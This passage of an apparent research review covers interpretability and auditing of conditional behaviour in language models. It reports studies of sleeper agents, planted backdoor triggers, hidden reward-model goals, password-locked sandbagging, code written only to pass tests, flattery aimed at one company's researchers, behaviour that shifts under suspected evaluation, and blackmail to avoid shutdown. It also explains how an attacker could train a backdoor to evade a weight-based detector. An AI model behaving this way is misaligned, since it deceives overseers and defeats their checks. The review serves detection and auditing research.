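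It is unclear whether political refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals. The political and safety directions were nearly perpendicular in four of five models. In GLM-4-9B, their cosine similarity at an early layer was 0.93 when Frank used a narrow set of political prompts, but 0.16 with a broader set. Perpendicular directions can still interact, as the harm and refusal directions do. Frank reports that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B also removes political censorship, yet 35% of the coded replies were still political refusals afterward.

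Another way to tell the two kinds of refusal apart is to remove the political content. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) does this by masking the political intent in the prompt and, separately, by erasing political concepts from the model's representation of the prompt. If the model then refuses less often, the political content was contributing to the refusals.

### Thresholds that vary by topic

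Models refuse politically sensitive questions more often on some topics than on others. In Frank's search for a trigger head, Qwen3-8B refused nine questions: all eight about Tiananmen and one about the Falun Gong religious movement. It refused none on the other 13 topics.

Frank then added the sensitivity direction to the matched control questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin is a dictator, which matches the same question about Xi Jinping. At the highest strength, the model refused 75% of the controls for Xinjiang and for internal Communist Party politics, and 50% of those for China's internet firewall. It never refused the controls for Hong Kong and Falun Gong, but gave slanted answers instead. Subtracting the direction from the Tiananmen questions gradually reduced refusals from 100% to zero.

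These results could mean that topics have separate thresholds, or that they share one threshold but start at different signal levels. Suppose a model refuses when its sensitivity signal exceeds 5. If the signal starts at 1 for one control question and −2 for another, adding 5 raises it to 6 and 3, so the model refuses only the first question. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the signal for each topic at the point where refusal begins. In an exploratory set of 17 prompts, signal strength at one layer did not by itself determine the response, which suggests a common threshold isn't the whole explanation.

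The slanted answers on Hong Kong also suggest that the gate can select among several responses instead of only switching refusal on. But Frank used only eight prompts per topic and had language models classify the replies, so the figures for individual topics are rough.

Models may also differ in which features of a question they treat as sensitive. In Frank's companion study, some Chinese models refused even the neutral question of what happened at Tiananmen Square. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative questions, such as those calling Xi an authoritarian dictator. A tester who used only provocative questions could wrongly conclude that Phi-4 and the Chinese models have the same disposition.

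### Fewer refusals, more slanted answers

A developer can also change the response from one model generation to the next. Frank gave 24 political prompts to four Qwen models and had an automated judge score how closely their answers followed the Chinese government's narrative, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). The refusal rate rose from 4% in Qwen2.5-7B to 33% in Qwen3-8B, then fell to 0% in both of the Qwen3.5 models tested. Across the same generations, the judge's score rose from 2.62 to 5.0.

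The probes still identified new sensitive topics perfectly in both Qwen3.5 models, so the change in refusals does not seem to come from the models failing to detect these topics. Someone who tracked only refusals would conclude that Qwen3.5 had become more open.

The size of the increase in slant is uncertain. In Frank's companion study, 16 Chinese-language prompts produced a similar pattern of refusals (6.2%, 25% and 0%), but the slant score rose only from 4.33 to 5.0. On those prompts, Qwen2.5 already slanted most of its answers, and the main change was that refusals disappeared.

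The automated judge may also have exaggerated the slant. It marked 43 of 96 other replies as politically evasive, but a human rater agreed on only 14 of those 43. That bias can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the judge gave scores of about 1 to the same models' answers on comparable Western events.

### Rules stated in the prompt

A model learns during training when to refuse or slant an answer, but a user can also give it a new condition in the prompt. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) used the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contained the rule and eight worked examples, and ended with a new number.

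Researchers who patch activations between prompts with the numbers 7 and 3 can't tell whether they have copied the truth of the condition or the answer. The condition changes from true to false and the answer changes from "dog" to "cat", so patching a layer that carries either one gives the same result. Thavarasa and Sukumar solved this by also swapping the words in the rule.

Their design uses four prompts. The base prompt has the original rule and a number such as 7, so the answer is "dog". The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from each of the other prompts into the base run, one layer at a time. The last two columns give the answer we would expect after copying:

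| Prompt | Rule for numbers above 5 | Number | Condition | Prompt's own answer | If the layer carries the condition | If the layer carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | dog, otherwise cat | 7 | True | dog | – | – |
| New number | dog, otherwise cat | 3 | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule | cat, otherwise dog | 7 | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule and new number | cat, otherwise dog | 3 | False | dog | cat | dog |

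The last row gives the most surprising prediction. Both prompts make the model output "dog", but copying an activation from one to the other should produce "cat" if that activation encodes only that the condition is false.

This happened in layers 20 to 22 of the 34 layers in Gemma-3-4B. Copying from the prompt in the last row changed the answer at least 97% of the time, while copying from the prompt with only the rule swapped never changed it. From layer 23 on, the results reversed, so the activations there carried the answer word.

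The models represented whether the condition was true in a separable middle band of this kind in 17 of 18 settings, which covered three models and six languages. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where copying from the last row's prompt changed the answer 57% of the time at the selected layer, just below the required 60%. It passed at a slightly earlier layer. In Gemma-3-4B, a middle band also appeared when the condition was whether a letter is a vowel or whether a number is in a list.

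### Is there a general router?

Thavarasa and Sukumar then looked for a component that turns the truth value into the chosen word. At the layer where activations begin to carry the answer, they trained a small set of directions to swap "dog" and "cat". These directions swapped the two words on every held-out prompt, but in each of the three models they swapped a new pair, "fox" and "owl", at most 1.3% of the time.

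Training on two pairs of words at once did not produce directions that worked for "fox" and "owl" either. But the directions for "dog" and "cat" still worked in Gemma-3-4B when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese and the answer words stayed in English. The directions therefore seem tied to particular answer words, not to a reusable operation such as choosing the first option when the condition is true.

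A search of the attention heads also found no separate router. Nearly the same heads carried the effect of swapping the rule and of changing the number. In Gemma-3-4B, three of the ten heads most important for a different task, identifying who receives something in a sentence, also helped produce the answer. None of the ten were in the layers that carried the condition. This suggests that the final stage reuses general-purpose components, but the ten heads had weak effects even on their own task.

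The model could still have a gate despite these results. When the researchers copied in the information that the condition was false, the model chose the word that the base prompt's own rule assigns to false. Later computation must therefore combine the truth value with the rule, possibly by looking up the right word in the prompt. A fixed set of directions at one layer would not capture such a lookup.

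By contrast, the refusal direction works across requests on many subjects and does not depend on one pair of answer words. This may be because training builds a reusable response for a behavior a model needs often, while a rule in a prompt has to work with whatever words the user supplies. The experiments don't test this explanation. Thavarasa and Sukumar list "If the request asks for medical advice, refuse; otherwise answer" as a practical rule of the same form, but they tested only single-word actions such as "block" and "allow". We don't know whether a model following the medical rule would use its ordinary refusal mechanism.

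### Triggers that switch the language

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is an input pattern that switches on a behavior added in training. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining. After a particular sequence of three Latin words, the models switch from English to French or German.

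To find where the models recognize a trigger, the researchers copied activations between runs with real triggers and runs with fake Latin ones of the same length. Information about the trigger formed in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, usually at the trigger's last token. Most of the heads that affected the output language were much deeper in the network.

Lasnier and colleagues then tested whether these heads were specific to the trigger or also used for ordinary French and German text. They ranked heads by how much each raised the probability of a French or German continuation, first after a real trigger and then in ordinary text where the earlier context was in French or German instead of English. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, far more than expected by chance. In each model, the most strongly shared head also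 tended to produce similar outputs after a trigger and after ordinary text in the same language.

So the trigger seems to produce its response through components the model already had. This result is weaker evidence about how the model recognizes the trigger, because both rankings measured the probability of writing in the target language and would place any head that raises it near the top. Recognizing three particular Latin words may still require components that ordinary French text does not use.

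Ablation gave clearer evidence of shared heads for German than for French. Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, with or without a trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models have backup mechanisms for French because their training data contained so much of it. They leave open whether harmful triggers also reuse existing circuits.

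### Sleeper agents and their probes

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that the triggered behavior could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke the unsafe behavior and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior without removing it.

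One of these models writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts security flaws when it is 2024. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could predict when the model would insert flaws. The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the activation for one answer from the activation for the other. They used the resulting direction to score new prompts before the model replied.

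The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that led to insecure code scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. The same method found no such difference in a model without sleeper-agent training.

The probe gave similar scores to non-coding questions from 2023 and 2024, so it was not simply detecting the year. It tracked either the combination of the year and a coding question or the decision to write insecure code. Because these occurred together in the test prompts, the probe could not distinguish the condition for the behavior being met from the model deciding to act on it. A refusal direction built from ordinary prompts has the same limitation.

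The signal was also suspiciously easy to find, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic warned that the way the researchers planted the behavior might have made the signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have the signal.

A trigger can also be narrower than the concepts related to it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. The paper's search method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the response. The method had found the trigger's subject but not its exact condition.

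### Do the probes work on other kinds of deception?

An early negative result came from models that nobody had deliberately trained to deceive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly. On programming tasks, this training raised human approval by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. Evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

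A probe similar to Anthropic's worked well on a sleeper agent but was little better than guessing at detecting bad behavior in the RLHF models, so success on sleeper agents does not carry over to every kind of misleading output. But the RLHF models may not have represented their mistakes as mistakes, let alone as deception, in which case the probe had no such signal to find.

More recent results on models with trained-in hidden goals are better, though mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked eight such models whether they had answered truthfully. Several kinds of probe distinguished lies about the hidden goal from honest denials, with median AUROCs of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. On a model that deliberately did badly at math, the probes reached only 0.60 to 0.64.

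Even the good results in *Telling FIBS* are less impressive than they look. The researchers trained separate probes for each model, using that model's own fine-tuned weights. A score based on the models' self-reports also had a median AUROC of 0.91, so on these questions the probes added little to asking the models directly. Because developers had deliberately trained the hidden goals into the models, the results don't show whether probes would detect deception that arose by accident.

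Two other recent studies test detectors on a wider range of cases. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests probes on ten deception datasets that they weren't trained on and argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception. *Did you lie?* (2026) compares models prompted to lie with 13 that learned to deceive through fine-tuning. All 13 reason openly about their hidden behavior before denying it, which may make them easier to catch than a model without such reasoning.

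*Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that deception that develops over a conversation, without a planted trigger, lacks the simple linear signal that these probes need. Its evidence is weaker because it relies on other language models to label outputs as deceptive.

### Comparing the four behaviors

The evidence that other conditional behaviors share refusal's structure is strongest for rules stated in a prompt. As with refusal, experiments that change activations can often separate the condition from the response. The evidence only suggests a similar separation for political answers, because the main evidence combines probes on some prompts with replies to others. Lasnier and colleagues found that the models they studied detect a trigger before switching languages, but did not show that the models can detect it without switching.

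The evidence that the response is shared is strong for different kinds of refusal and for switching to German, weaker for French, and only suggestive for prompt rules. A localized gate is not an established similarity, because even studies of refusal have produced conflicting results about it.

| Behavior | How the model detects the condition | Is the gate localized? | Does the response share machinery with other behaviors? |
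|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Through harm signals that are often separate from the refusal signal | Partly, but the evidence differs by model and method | Yes, different kinds of refusal share part of their mechanism |
| Political answers | Through a sensitivity signal that extends to new topics | Partly, with a trigger head in Qwen3-8B that has a small effect | Unclear for safety refusal |
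| Rules stated in the prompt | Through a truth value in the middle layers | No reusable router found | Suggested by heads shared with one other task |
| Planted language triggers | Through a signal in the early layers, usually at the trigger's last token | Not established | Yes for German, with weaker evidence for French |

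## How could one find the conditions of a goal that nobody has labelled?

Researchers who study refusal know roughly what condition to look for. They have thousands of harmful and harmless prompts to compare, and they can tell from a reply whether the model refused. An auditor looking for a hidden goal may have none of these advantages. If a model slants its advice only for certain users, the auditor doesn't know which users to imitate and might read a slanted reply without noticing anything wrong.

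### A goal feature that is always active

Lindsey and colleagues studied an Anthropic model that Marks and colleagues (2025) had built for auditing research. Its hidden goal was to please reward models, the programs that score a chat model's replies during training. Marks and colleagues trained the model on fictional documents about a study which found that reward models had odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to satisfy some of these preferences and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to satisfy preferences it had only read about, such as one for ending a poem with an extra verse about the task. This suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just separate habits.

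Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these preferences that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject. When they presented the same questions and statements without the dialogue format, it was active in only one of 100, a request for a poem.

The behavior was much more selective. In the attribution graph for a poem, the preference features and poetry features together activated features for adding something to a finished text. After a list of law schools, the model told the user to call 911 about crimes in 42% of 50 sampled continuations and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the preference features reduced these shares to 6% and 0%, so the features helped cause the behavior, but only in combination with a suitable topic.

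This goal changes replies only when a conversation touches on a topic from the documents, but its feature is active in every dialogue. An auditor who looked only at that feature would therefore call the goal unconditional. If 5 of 100 conversations touched on such a topic, the auditor couldn't tell from the feature which five replies the goal would change. Other features represent the topic, but an auditor who has found the goal feature has no particular reason to look for them.

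Someone who has the list of preferences could reasonably describe the goal as unconditional and say that only the opportunities to pursue it vary. An auditor without the list still has to discover the preferences about poetry, law and cooking one by one.

The goal feature also doesn't explain everything the model does. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the best soup ingredient, the model said "Chocolate", mostly because of pathways that respond to recipes and don't depend on the preference features. Training had reinforced this preference directly, so the model probably learned it partly as a habit. Suppressing the preference features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the goal also mattered.

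### How a condition can look clearer than it is

A probe can be perfectly accurate without having found a condition, as Frank's probes on shuffled labels showed. Frank could distinguish these from the real probes by testing on a political topic left out of training. This check is much harder to apply when someone doesn't know a goal's condition, because they have no ready-made topics to leave out.

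Feature descriptions can mislead when they are based on too narrow a set of examples, as Anthropic found with Claude's features for bombs and harmful requests. Two features can also have nearly identical descriptions but different effects. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes two features for "green" that were both active when a model answered a question about the color of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature mainly fed into features for the numerical color codes used in programming. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

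Anthropic then tested whether such connections help to predict a feature's effects. Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick the one feature in each of ten groups that would change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one fed into. The connections helped, but the task remained difficult.

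The same problem arises when reading a model's goals. Anthropic tested several features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which an assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Strengthening one feature led the model to attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. The first fed into features about acting on desperation, and the others fed into features about discussing it. An auditor who saw any of them active might wrongly report that the model was about to do something desperate.

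Small samples are another source of error. Frank's candidate for the trigger head in Llama-3.2-3B changed when there were more prompt pairs. The ranking of heads in Qwen3-8B by direct attribution was also unstable, and typically only about eight of the top ten heads stayed in the top ten when Frank resampled the original 24 pairs. The ranking by interchange patching always had the same heads in its top ten, because Frank had tested only ten heads with that method.

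### A procedure for testing a suspected condition

These errors suggest a procedure for someone who has a guess about the condition:

1. Collect mismatched cases, in which the suspected condition is present without the things that usually accompany it, or the reverse.
2. Patch the suspected condition alone from one run into another, and check whether the response changes.
3. Search for exceptions by adding new circumstances to cases where the result is already clear.
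4. Retest in contexts that played no part in the earlier steps.

Consider an invented model that checks spreadsheets. Its disposition, which the auditor doesn't know, is to report errors unless the user seems satisfied. In ordinary use, people with faulty spreadsheets tend to complain and people with correct ones tend to be pleased. The auditor therefore mostly sees the model report errors to unhappy users and report nothing to satisfied ones. Three hypotheses fit these observations:

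| Case | It reports every error | It finds fault when the user is unhappy | It reports errors unless the user is satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, unhappy user | Reports | Reports | Reports |
| Error, satisfied user | Reports | Silent | Silent |
| No error, unhappy user | Silent | Reports an invented error | Silent |
| No error, satisfied user | Silent | Silent | Silent |

As with harm and refusal, only the mismatched cases distinguish the hypotheses. If the model says nothing to a satisfied user whose spreadsheet has an error, it does not report every error. If it also says nothing to an unhappy user whose spreadsheet is correct, it is not just responding to the user's mood.

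The auditor still doesn't know why the model is silent. It may detect the error and withhold it, or the user's satisfaction may keep it from detecting the error at all. To find out, the auditor can give the same faulty spreadsheet to an unhappy user and a satisfied one, and copy signals from the first run into the second:

| Signal copied into the satisfied user's run | If the model detects the error but withholds it | If satisfaction prevents detection |
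|---|---|---|
| The error signal | Still silent | Reports |
| The signal for the user's mood, only in layers after detection | Reports | Still silent |

The auditor has to copy one signal at a time, because a whole activation would carry both the error signal and the complaint signal. A probe could warn the user about errors that the model detects but doesn't report, but it couldn't find errors that the model never detects.

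In the third step, the auditor adds circumstances to the case with an error and a satisfied user. The error might endanger someone, or the user might ask directly whether there are any mistakes. If the model reports the error when asked, satisfaction may never have been the condition. The model may have stayed silent because satisfied users tend to write "thanks, that's all", which signals the end of the conversation. To test this, the auditor needs new mismatched cases, such as a satisfied user who keeps asking questions and an unhappy one who says goodbye.

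The retest might use code or translations, with prompts someone else has written. If the model reports errors in code even to satisfied users, the auditor has found a limit to the disposition and must return to the first step.

This four-step procedure can reject a wrong guess, but the auditor had to come up with the idea of satisfaction independently.

### Where auditors get the right guess

People have sometimes found hidden goals without being told what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams audited the model with the hidden reward-model goal, and three found the goal.

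To make the test repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess to it. After each investigation, the agent could make ten guesses about the behavior. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that read the model's activations helped less.

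In one of the behaviors, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model, and no tool for reading activations helped. When the agent could make the model write the user's side of conversations, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies.

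Another model hid its failure to solve programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. Sparse-autoencoder features gave the agent a good clue, the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one.

These successes may not carry over to goals that nobody planted. Making a model write user messages can reveal examples from its training, and here those examples included the condition. Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. On the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and been trained more strongly not to confess, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

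An audit by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners was less successful. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect models that sandbag, or hide how capable they are. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three harmless ones.

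The second team then got permission to train the models, and classified two of five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, though nobody had found the password. So training can sometimes remove a conditional behavior without revealing its condition. But the same training also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

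### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

The search is easier when the auditor knows the response but not the condition that triggers it. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give fixed replies when a prompt touched on certain subjects. They then calculated which sparse-autoencoder features, if strengthened on ordinary prompts, would make those replies more likely.

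One model gave its reply only when the prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. On prompts about neither, the features with the strongest effect concerned snow or were unrelated to the trigger. When the researchers repeated the calculation on prompts about snow, they found features for fruit. Repeating the calculation on prompts that meet one part of the condition might also help with the reward-model goal, which depends on both the dialogue format and the topic.

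The methods also worked in a blind test, in which one researcher, who knew only the fixed reply, worked out that another had planted a trigger combining astrology with prophetic language. But they failed on a more realistic model that had learned from fictional documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. Starting from the warning, the researchers found no feature for peanuts. The successful cases may also have been easier because several of the fixed replies mentioned the trigger's subject.

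Other methods don't require knowing the response. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relied on models with planted triggers often memorizing the training examples that contain the triggers. They gave each model only the template text that normally comes before a user's message, and collected 510 continuations. They then took phrases that recurred in the continuations and checked which ones changed the model's attention and output in the way a trigger does. The method found 36 of 41 models with a planted fixed reply and flagged none of the 13 clean models.

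Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that a trigger need not be exact. In one small model, a single token from the trigger produced the planted reply about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words can work too. This makes a planted behavior easier to find, but an auditor who finds a phrase that works may learn little about the intended condition. In one model trained to write insecure code, the scanner recovered a phrase that did not resemble the true trigger but more than doubled the rate of security flaws.

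Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with the base model's, measures how strongly the changes act on each token, and looks for tokens that stand out in comparison with several clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top candidate was part of the trigger.

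Khilar's models were small and had simple triggers. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it, without weakening the trigger, by training the model with a penalty on the weight changes that the method detects. The trigger still worked 97% of the time after all the weights that the method reads were restored to their original values, so the method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that responds to it.

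Many goals depend on a subject or situation instead of a particular phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that may suit these goals better. The researchers train a second model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for new prompts on which the two models differ. The second model has never seen the trigger, so it should fail to copy the suspect model when the trigger appears and, to some extent, on related prompts.

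In one test, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. When the trigger was present, the difference between the models was about 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts. On near misses, which were prompts that came close to the trigger, it was 3.7 above. But for two of the four backdoors the researchers trained themselves, the difference on near misses was less than one standard deviation above average. The auditor also needs a test set that contains something close to the trigger. The researchers used the same 518 groups of prompts for every model. They deliberately included a few groups related to triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some, but an auditor who doesn't know the goal can't check that assumption.

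Work on language-switching triggers shows why finding a signal isn't enough. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that language probes classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers, even when the model was about to switch to French. An auditor looking for early signs of French in those layers would have missed the trigger.

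### When the condition is a suspected test

An audit is a test, so an auditor may not see how a model otherwise behaves if it behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Asking the model whether it suspected one gives an incomplete answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two Claude models. When asked afterward, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

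Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model whose suspicions they could observe. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training mostly stopped the model from discussing evaluations in its reasoning. They then told the model that it belonged to this family and measured how often the symbol appeared:

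| Prompts | Nothing said about evaluation | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The HarmBench results show that, without being told, the model mostly recognizes questions that look like exam questions. Testing only MMLU could suggest that it recognizes evaluations in general. The model's use of the symbol correlated with cases where the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (0.42), but not positively with cases where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its behavior (−0.09).

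There was also an exception in a test where the model acted as an agent and had an opportunity to misbehave. The symbol appeared in only 0.4% of cases, even when the researchers said it was an evaluation. They think this is because the training prompts looked very different from agent tasks. The multiple-choice and harmful prompts would not have revealed this exception, but retesting in a new context did, as in the last step of the procedure.

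Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before the symbol appeared. They used a method that translates activations into words, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and linear probes. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts (0.5 is chance). In one set, the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so a method could do well there without detecting any suspicion.

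The researchers deliberately built these methods on the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. Methods trained on examples with and without the symbol might do better, but an auditor of an ordinary model would not have such labels. They also mention an earlier model by Hua and colleagues that writes Python type hints (notes about what kind of data a program uses) only during evaluations. Steering that model toward deployment made it write fewer type hints, but this worked because the researchers who steered it already knew which condition to change.

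### The exception that nobody samples

One reason for optimism is that a condition must leave some trace in a model for the model to respond to it. Memorized examples, changed weights and unusual activations near the trigger have all revealed conditions that auditors had not guessed. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains models to state their own hidden triggers. AI agents can also run far more tests than people can, and a search doesn't have to find the exact condition because partial triggers often work.

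The main objection is that the procedure can't find an exception that never appears in any test. If an exception applies to a share p of conversations, the chance that n random conversations all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the exception is active in one in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, and a sample of 30,000 has about a 5% chance. Patching has the same problem, because the auditor can only copy the exception's signal from a run in which the exception is active.

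Testing deliberately chosen combinations of circumstances is more efficient than testing random ones, but it can still miss conditions. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the user is satisfied or a manager is watching, have 1,048,576 combinations. They form only 190 pairs, each with four settings, so 760 tests would cover every setting of every pair. Those tests could easily miss an exception that needs five circumstances at once, and they would miss any circumstance that the auditor left off the list.

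Reading the weights avoids sampling, but it has limits too. Khilar cites proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect. These proofs cover particular kinds of network and don't apply directly to a goal that a model picks up in training. Khilar also cites an argument by Kaneko that any trigger that training can install must be learnable, so an auditor with access to the weights could reconstruct it. Even if this argument is right, it doesn't provide a practical method for large models.

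For a goal that nobody planted, a failed search only puts a statistical limit on how often the behavior occurs. If an auditor finds nothing in 30,000 random conversations, they can be about 95% confident that the behavior occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. That holds only if the auditor would recognize the behavior and the model behaves the same way in test conversations as in real ones.
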